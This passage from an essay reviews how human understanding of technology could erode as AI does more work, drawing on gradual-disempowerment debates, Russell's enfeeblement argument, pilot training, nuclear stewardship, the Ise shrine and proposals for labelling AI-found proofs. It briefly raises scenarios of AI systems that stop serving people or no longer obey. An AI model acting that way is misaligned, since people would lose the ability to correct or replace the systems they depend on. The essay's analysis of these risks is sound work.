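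Understanding matters on both counts. The ability to run and repair things is one of the goods people could offer, and they would need some understanding to notice that a system had stopped caring about them. But Mohseni derives these results from assumed rather than measured payoffs. The model also assumes that people's leverage falls as AI becomes more capable. Mohseni cites an opposing argument by Barnett that an AI with no need of humans also has less reason to harm them.

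*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, with every feedback loop making matters worse. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise against it and sometimes reverse it, and expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds. This difference in speed is encouraging, because slower countries could keep skills that others had lost.

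Opposition alone would not bring the skills back, though. The public could switch off an AI system only if people or other machines could do its work. Early on, there would still be people who could take over, but after fifty years of dependence, protesters might have to choose between keeping the AI and losing electricity.

Other critics think the problem disappears if everyone has an AI system that faithfully serves them. One commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a review of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, compares such a system to prosthetic legs, which make their owner more capable, rather than to a sedan chair, in which other people carry the passenger. One of the paper's authors replies that faithful assistants might still fail to solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. If several hostile states each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might end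 the states' arms race or might only find cleverer ways to continue it. The author is unsure whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

The comparison to prosthetic legs is a good answer to the fear that AI will stop doing as it is told. It doesn't address the loss of technical knowledge, because someone can walk very well on prosthetic legs even if nobody alive knows how to make them.

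Some of these pressures could appear long before AI can run an economy alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI. If those teams do better, but their human members have let the AI's values shape the work, important work could drift away from what people care about while people still nominally held every job. The study presents this as a possible link to Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, which it describes as more permanent and widespread than anything in individual conversations.

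### Weakened by help

Russell describes a related danger, enfeeblement, in *Human Compatible* (2019). He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning what their civilisation knows, or roughly ten years for everyone who has ever lived. Each generation had to learn it to keep civilisation running. If machines hold the knowledge and do the work, that reason for learning goes away, even if the machines always do what people want.

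In *If We Succeed*, Russell imagines people becoming "lotus eaters, progressively enfeebled" as machines take over the management of civilisation. A well-designed machine might foresee this and help less, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. But effort is tiring and people tend to be short-sighted, so Russell fears they will choose machines that help a little more than they should. People could therefore become enfeebled even if AI does exactly what they ask. Whether such AI serves human ends depends on whether we count what people want now or what they would want for their grandchildren.

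Russell bases his forecast on incentives and on Forster's story "The Machine Stops", not on data about any real society. Critics could also object that it is patronising for a machine to refuse to help adults for their own good. Russell agrees that people should not become the machines' children, and says that nobody has a good model for the relationship between people and such machines.

Russell doubts the common hope that curiosity would keep humanity learning, because he thinks scientific curiosity is a product of cultures that needed and rewarded knowledge. The historical evidence is mixed. Robert Boyle, Henry Cavendish and Charles Darwin were rich enough never to need a job, and they worked hard at science anyway. But most rich people did not become scientists, and those three lived when an amateur could still discover something nobody knew. A curious person in Russell's future could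 only learn what the machines already understood. Chess players accept that, but it is less clear that enough people would study metallurgy under the same conditions.

### If the AI fails or somebody cuts it off

AI could become unavailable without any general disaster. A fault could spread through many copies of the same system, a war could destroy data centres, or a country that relied on foreign AI could lose access in a trade dispute. People who still understood the work would be insurance against such a loss, and a rough calculation shows when that insurance would be worth paying for.

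Suppose that keeping enough people in training and practice costs a country 1 per cent of its output every year. If the AI failed, the country would lose the equivalent of two years' output with these people and ten without them. Having them would therefore save eight years' output. The annual cost is 1/800 of that saving, so the training and practice are worth their cost if the chance of failure is greater than about 1 in 800 a year.

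These numbers are invented, but they help show where the two sides disagree. If the AI were more reliable than that, and money were all that mattered, the country would do better without the insurance. But no one can demonstrate such reliability from experience with systems that are a few years old and change every few months. The calculation also assumes the country survives. Heidari and Mohseni argue that, in the extreme, human survival depends on keeping the ability to "reconstruct, revise, or replace" the systems people rely on. Even a very unlikely loss would justify a much larger premium if nobody could recover from it.

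### Could people learn it all again?

The harm from losing understanding depends heavily on how quickly people could regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that humanity could stay numerous and prosperous while losing its influence over the future, but that the loss would be permanent only if people also had no realistic way to restore that influence. Relearning how the systems work is one way to restore it.

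Most writing about recovery concerns the aftermath of a catastrophe. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that civilisation would probably recover even if 99 per cent of people died. The survivors, about 80 million people, would have libraries, tools, buildings and much better crops than the first farmers had. He cites Hiroshima, which regained its population little more than a decade after the atomic bomb, although it had help from the rest of Japan.

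The astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell wrote *The Knowledge* (2014) as a handbook for such survivors. They would live at first on what they could scavenge, and could later skip some of the stages their ancestors went through. People who know that germs cause disease can wash their hands with soap long before they can build a microscope. Both authors worry about energy, because the first industrial societies used up much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. Their conclusions are reasoned guesses, since nobody has ever had to rebuild an industrial civilisation from scratch.

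A disaster that killed 99 per cent of people at random would spare about 1 per cent of the experts in every trade. The world has more than ten million doctors, so over 100,000 would survive and could teach others. By contrast, if AI had done all the medicine for a century, everyone might be alive and healthy when it failed, but there might be no doctors. Still, a society that had lost only its experts would have its roads, factories and schools, and billions of people to choose students from.

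Those students would have books, but some books would help much more than others. At around 16, the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan got a collection of about 5,000 mathematical results, most of them with little or no proof. He worked through it alone and went on to make remarkable discoveries. But he also spent years rediscovering things that European mathematicians already knew, and he had only a vague idea of what counted as a proof until he worked with them. A genius can learn a lot from bare results, but most people would need textbooks that start at the beginning. Such textbooks already exist for nearly everything people knew before AI.

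People could also learn from surviving machines, and they would learn most from the older ones. Around 2010, a group of enthusiasts worked out in detail how a 1975 computer chip, the 6502, operates. They removed its casing, photographed the circuits through a microscope and traced the connections between about 3,500 transistors. A modern processor has tens of billions of transistors, and many of their parts are too small to see with visible light. Studying it that way would require equipment nearly as advanced as the chip.

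Relearning a whole industry might take a generation or two under good conditions. Japan opened its first railway in 1872 with British engineers and locomotives. It completed its first home-built locomotive in 1893, 21 years later, still under a British engineer, Richard Francis Trevithick. Throughout that time, Japan had teachers and could buy what it could not yet make from foreign suppliers. Relearning without teachers would presumably take longer, but the historical cases range from a few years to many centuries and give no reliable average.

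If AI failed, people might have little time to relearn the skills it had replaced. The world's stored grain would last only a few months without a new harvest, so the most urgent skills are those needed to supply food, water and electricity. Some of these systems also depend on each other. Most large power stations need outside electricity to start, so grid operators pay a few stations to keep equipment that can start without it. If AI ran the grid and also depended on it for power, people would have to be able to restart one without the other.

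Nobody has tested whether AI-designed technology would be harder to relearn than human-designed technology. We might expect it to be, since no human teacher would ever have understood it, and it might depend on materials that only other AI-designed machines could make. But AI could also document its designs thoroughly and write courses that taught them to beginners in stages. Liu Cixin's gods left humanity a complete archive but no such course. An AI system could write one while it was still working, as long as somebody asked for it and real students tried it out.

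People might not need to relearn the newest technology. If an AI-designed drug factory stopped and nobody could restart it, chemists could go back to older drugs with published recipes. Replacing a system with something simpler requires much less understanding than reconstructing it, so replacement is the most promising of Heidari and Mohseni's three options.

Going back to older technology works only if it can still support everyone. About half the people alive today eat food grown with synthetic fertiliser, which chemists learned to make on a large scale shortly before the First World War. Farmers could return to the methods of 1900, but they could not feed eight billion people that way. If AI-designed crops and power plants one day support a much larger population, people could still use today's textbooks to farm and generate electricity, but they could not produce enough for everyone.

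## What could keep human understanding alive?

People would have less to relearn in an emergency if some had kept practising. Airlines, nuclear weapons laboratories and a Japanese shrine already pay people to practise skills that their daily work seldom requires.

### Practice that somebody pays for

American airline pilots have to practise flying by hand even though an autopilot does most of their flying. *Pilots*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires them to complete exercises in a realistic simulator every 24 months. They fly slowly, fly a departure and an arrival on instruments, cope with unreliable airspeed readings, and recover from a stall and from an upset, in which the aircraft pitches or rolls far beyond its normal limits. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued the rule in 2013 and gave airlines until 2019 to comply. The airspeed exercise is a good choice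 because nearly all the pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator failed to cope with false readings. But two years is a long gap, and pilots in an older experiment had forgotten a good deal of procedure after four months without flying.

Pilots can practise flying by hand on ordinary flights. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is guidance rather than law, recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand when conditions allow. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It also warns that many of the standard exercises may not reveal pilots' real skill because pilots know them so well. It recommends that instructors add surprises, such as an approach from 20 miles out without a flight director, automatic thrust or help from air traffic control.

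Not every airline has gone along with this. PBS's *Report government not ensuring airline pilots skills are sharp* describes an audit in which two of the nine airlines visited discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a more recent survey of just over 20 airlines, in which some respondents said that pilots avoid manual flying because they fear the airline's data monitoring will flag their mistakes. The least experienced pilots tend to practise least. The survey is small and relies on managers' impressions, but it suggests that a safety system can discourage pilots from practising skills they need to fly safely.

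The United States has tried to preserve a rare skill, nuclear weapon design, without the test explosions that designers used to learn from. Since its last test in 1992, designers have worked with supercomputers, powerful lasers, and experiments on plutonium that stop short of a chain reaction. The directors of the weapons laboratories report every year on whether the warheads still work and whether a test explosion is necessary. The two laboratories that design warheads, Los Alamos and Livermore, also check each other's work. In 2015 Congress added a programme to exercise the full range of design skills and pass them on to younger staff.

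Some of these experiments let designers discover that their predictions are wrong, a chance they lost when testing stopped. Simulations had predicted that a giant laser at Livermore would ignite a pellet of fusion fuel by 2012. It did not, and the scientists needed ten more years to get more energy out of the pellet than the laser put in. The whole weapons effort cost about $19 billion in 2024, although most of that went on warheads and factories rather than expertise. It also had gaps, as the Fogbank episode showed. Nobody can be sure how well today's designers would do with a new weapon, because finding out would require the kind of test they have given up.

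Carpenters at the Ise shrine in Japan keep their skills by rebuilding the same halls every 20 years. The first rebuilding took place in 690 and the most recent in 2013. A carpenter can learn the work in his twenties, lead part of it in his forties and advise on it in his sixties. The carpenters build each new hall on a plot beside the old one and take the old one down later, so they have a full-size model to work from as well as drawings.

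Civil wars interrupted the rebuilding for more than 120 years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. It resumed probably because carpenters elsewhere in Japan had kept building in wood. Details of the halls have changed over time, however. The 2013 rebuilding cost about 55 billion yen (more than $500 million at the time), including the work of weavers, swordsmiths and other craftspeople who remade the shrine's treasures.

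Remaking something at regular intervals preserves the ability to make it, which is less than understanding it. A carpenter can cut a joint perfectly without knowing how a different wood would behave. Repetition does expose changes in materials, though. If the Oak Ridge plant had made a small batch of Fogbank every few years, its workers would have stayed in practice and probably noticed that the purer ingredient didn't work. Nobody could afford to rebuild every chip factory every 20 years, but a company could make small batches of critical parts without AI.

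### Saying what nobody understands

Heidari and Mohseni propose a two-part test for deciding which scientific tasks to hand over to AI. Under the first part, human understanding, scientists may delegate a task only if their community can still understand, defend and contest the results independently, and will keep the skills to do so. Under the second, human direction, accountable people must judge which questions matter and what the findings mean.

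How much scientists can delegate under this test depends on where their understanding comes from. In a systematic review, which brings together all the studies on a question, understanding comes mainly from comparing the studies, so scientists can leave finding and screening them to AI. Ethnographers learn about a community by getting to know its members, so having AI do this instead would change the research itself.

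Heidari and Mohseni accept that people will use some results before anyone understands them, and they want scientists to label these clearly. A verified finding is a result whose correctness has been checked, for example by replication or a proof assistant. An understood finding is a verified one that people can also explain, defend and contest. Four rules go with the labels:

1. Anyone who reports a result found by AI states whether any human can explain why it holds.
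2. Anyone whose argument relies on a result that is not understood says so.
3. Funders pay for the work of explaining such results, and universities give credit for it.
4. That work starts with results that many others depend on, that would do costly or lasting harm if they failed, or that affect decisions about what people should pursue.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, passes the test's requirement for direction, because a mathematician chose the problem and answers for the result. It does not yet pass the requirement for understanding, so its label would be "verified". Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the hypothesis, and anyone who now used one of them as established would have to say that it depends on a proof nobody fully understands. They could sometimes avoid this by showing that the theorem needs only the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, whose proof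 specialists have explained. The rule about dependence therefore gives people a reason to look for proofs they understand better. Because so many theorems depend on the Riemann hypothesis, explaining its proof would also be a high priority for funding.

Two labels are too few for this proof, because Alpöge can explain its strategy but nobody has shown which steps are essential. Stating which parts people can explain would be more useful. Still, labels take very little effort to add, and colleagues can expose a false label by questioning the author. The labels are too new to have a track record, and they preserve understanding only if somebody acts on them.

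### Rewarding explanation

Mathematicians began to organise before this year's most famous proofs appeared. After a conference in Leiden in 2025, a working group of 16 wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The group asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, credit the earlier work behind their results, and take full responsibility for correctness. It wants professional bodies to insist on peer-reviewed publication and to support research laboratories independent of industry. It also suggests requiring human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools find.

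A required description would do more for understanding than disclosure would, if its author could answer questions about it. But the declaration binds nobody, and the working group acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognised role in companies' decisions. Four months after the declaration appeared, OpenAI announced 377 results at once. The blogger profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, agrees with the declaration's values but objects that its recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics.

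Tao calls the declaration an excellent starting point, and his own proposals concern what mathematicians reward. Mathematicians have long treated solving open problems as a stand-in for their other goals. That worked because anyone who solved a hard problem usually also developed new methods, trained students and improved the theory. AI can now produce solutions without these other benefits. Tao would therefore give less credit for proving a result first and more for digesting the proof, which includes explaining it, refereeing it and fitting it into textbooks.

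He also suggests that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a proof assistant has checked the result. This rule is stricter than labelling. It would give authors a strong reason to learn what their AI had found, but would also keep correct and useful results out of the journals, and authors would probably post those results online anyway. The ability to give such a talk seems a better condition for a job or a prize than for publication.

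Changing what researchers are rewarded for costs little money but takes a lot of experts' time, because a hiring committee can count theorems in an afternoon but has to read an explanation to judge it. Heidari and Mohseni suggest that committees read only a few works chosen by each candidate. They also suggest judging supervisors by their former students' later independent work, because a supervisor with AI can easily add a student's name to more papers.

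### Practising without AI

Heidari and Mohseni recommend that beginners work without AI on the parts of research that build skill until they can do and criticise those parts independently. Supervisors would decide when a student was ready rather than require a fixed number of repetitions. Students could still use AI as a tutor. Examiners would test them through oral examinations, live analyses, and critiques of unfamiliar papers.

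This fits the experiments in which people learned less when AI gave them the answers, but nobody has tested it over a whole doctorate. Each field would still have to decide which skills its students should learn. Statisticians no longer need to be quick at long division, and a department that insisted on every old skill would waste years of its students' time. The skills most worth protecting are probably those needed to notice and diagnose a machine's mistakes. Aviation has a short list of exercises for these skills, and most professions could write a similar list.

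A school could go further and ban pupils from using generative AI at all. A ban would protect the years when children learn to read, write and calculate, and it would be easy to announce. But teachers cannot see what happens at home, so it would work best where pupils do the important practice in class. It would also rule out even tutoring systems that withhold the answer. Schools could measure the ban's effect by giving pupils the same unaided tests each year and comparing the results with those of similar schools that allow AI.

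### Should AI give worse advice?

Acemoglu and colleagues analyse a stranger policy, in which a regulator makes AI advice deliberately less precise so that people have more reason to learn. The regulator does this by adding random errors to the advice. If the AI's precision is τ and the precision of the added errors is κ, people receive advice with a precision of

1 / (1/τ + 1/κ)

If the advice has a precision τ of 4, it falls within one unit of the truth 95 per cent of the time. Adding errors with a precision of 4/3 reduces the advice's precision to 1, and it then falls within one unit of the truth only 68 per cent of the time.

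The best policy in their model has two phases. The regulator first withholds all AI advice until people have rebuilt enough general knowledge, then allows advice up to a permanent limit on its precision. If people have enough general knowledge to begin with, the regulator can skip the first phase. In a very large community where effort responds strongly to rewards (an elasticity of 8), the limit would be about 89 per cent of the precision at which knowledge collapses.

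No government has tried this, and it would be hard to defend to a patient who received worse advice than the doctor's software could have given. The model's measure of a policy is average welfare over an unlimited future, so harm during a moratorium of any finite length has no effect on it. A regulator would also have to know the collapse point, which depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured. And people could evade the limit by running an unrestricted model on their own computers. The idea makes more sense in a classroom, where a tutor can do something similar by giving hints instead of answers, and a pupil's mistakes do less harm.

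Acemoglu and colleagues' alternative is to pool human knowledge better, which helps in their model without requiring anyone to accept worse advice. Companies could publish what they learn from failures, and experts could maintain shared libraries like Lean's Mathlib. Pooling is a much better policy to start with, because it would be worth doing even if the fear of collapse proved groundless. But a community has to share far more to withstand slightly better AI, and people still have to learn in order to have something to share.

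Compulsory training would help as well, because it makes people's effort less sensitive to rewards. Unlike noisy advice, it already exists in many professions.

### Competition and private use

The institutions that have kept old skills in practice do not compete with rivals that skip it. Every American airline is subject to the same training rule, the weapons laboratories work for a single government, and no one competes with the builders of the Ise shrine on price. Most employers do face such rivals. If practice takes up 5 per cent of a firm's working time, a rival that skips it can charge less immediately. The firm benefits from the practice only when the AI fails, and by then the rival may have hired away the people who practised. Laboratories that compete for grants face the same pressure from others that publish more and teach less.

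A rule removes this advantage only among those it covers, so a country that required its engineers to practise could still lose business to one that did not. Customers or governments could instead pay for the ability directly, as grid operators pay some power stations to stay able to restart without outside electricity. A health service could pay hospitals whose staff pass an unannounced test with the software switched off.

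Private use of AI is harder to control. Heidari and Mohseni concede that nobody can see whether a researcher formed an interpretation before asking an AI for one. In their own paper, for example, Heidari discloses that the wording of the two-part test came from Claude's suggestions, which she adopted with minor changes. This is compatible with the test because she can defend the wording herself, but readers know about Claude's role only because she told them. Harsh penalties would discourage such disclosures.

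Testing what people can do unaided is more practical than monitoring how they work, but it has two weaknesses. First, people train for the test, which is why the FAA wants surprises in the simulator. Second, the examiners need the skill too. Halldale recounts that a senior instructor struggled even to fly straight and level after switching off the automation. If instructors lose a skill, they may lower the standard without noticing, so examiners should also take unaided tests.

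### How few people are enough?

A society can keep a skill with far fewer people than now use it, but a handful is too few. Suppose each expert trains an average of one successor per generation, though by chance some train none and others train two or three (a Poisson distribution). If nobody intervenes, a skill that starts with 10 experts has about an 18 per cent chance of dying out within ten generations. With 20 experts the chance is about 3 per cent, and with 50 it is about 1 in 5,500.

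In reality, people can recruit more apprentices when numbers fall, so a well-run group might manage with fewer than 50. But the calculation treats each expert's chances as independent, and 50 people at one site could all lose their jobs on the same day, so several groups in different countries would be safer. Having enough people also does not guarantee quality. In Henrich's model, where learners copy the best practitioner, maintaining a difficult craft requires hundreds of learners, although good teaching and written explanations should reduce that number considerably.

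A few experts can keep a skill alive, but they may be too few to do all the work a society needs. If 50 experts each trained four others every five years, and their students did the same, there would be more than 31,000 experts after 20 years. That would be fast enough to revive production of an unusual alloy, but far too slow for electricity or clean water, where a society needs enough trained crews to take over within days.

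The total cost depends on how many separate skills modern technology requires. Nobody has counted them, but if there were 20,000, keeping 50 people trained in each would take a million people, or about one in 8,000 people alive today. At $100,000 each, their pay would come to $100 billion a year, roughly 0.1 per cent of world output. Equipment might cost much more, because people who make computer chips, for example, need a chip factory to practise in.
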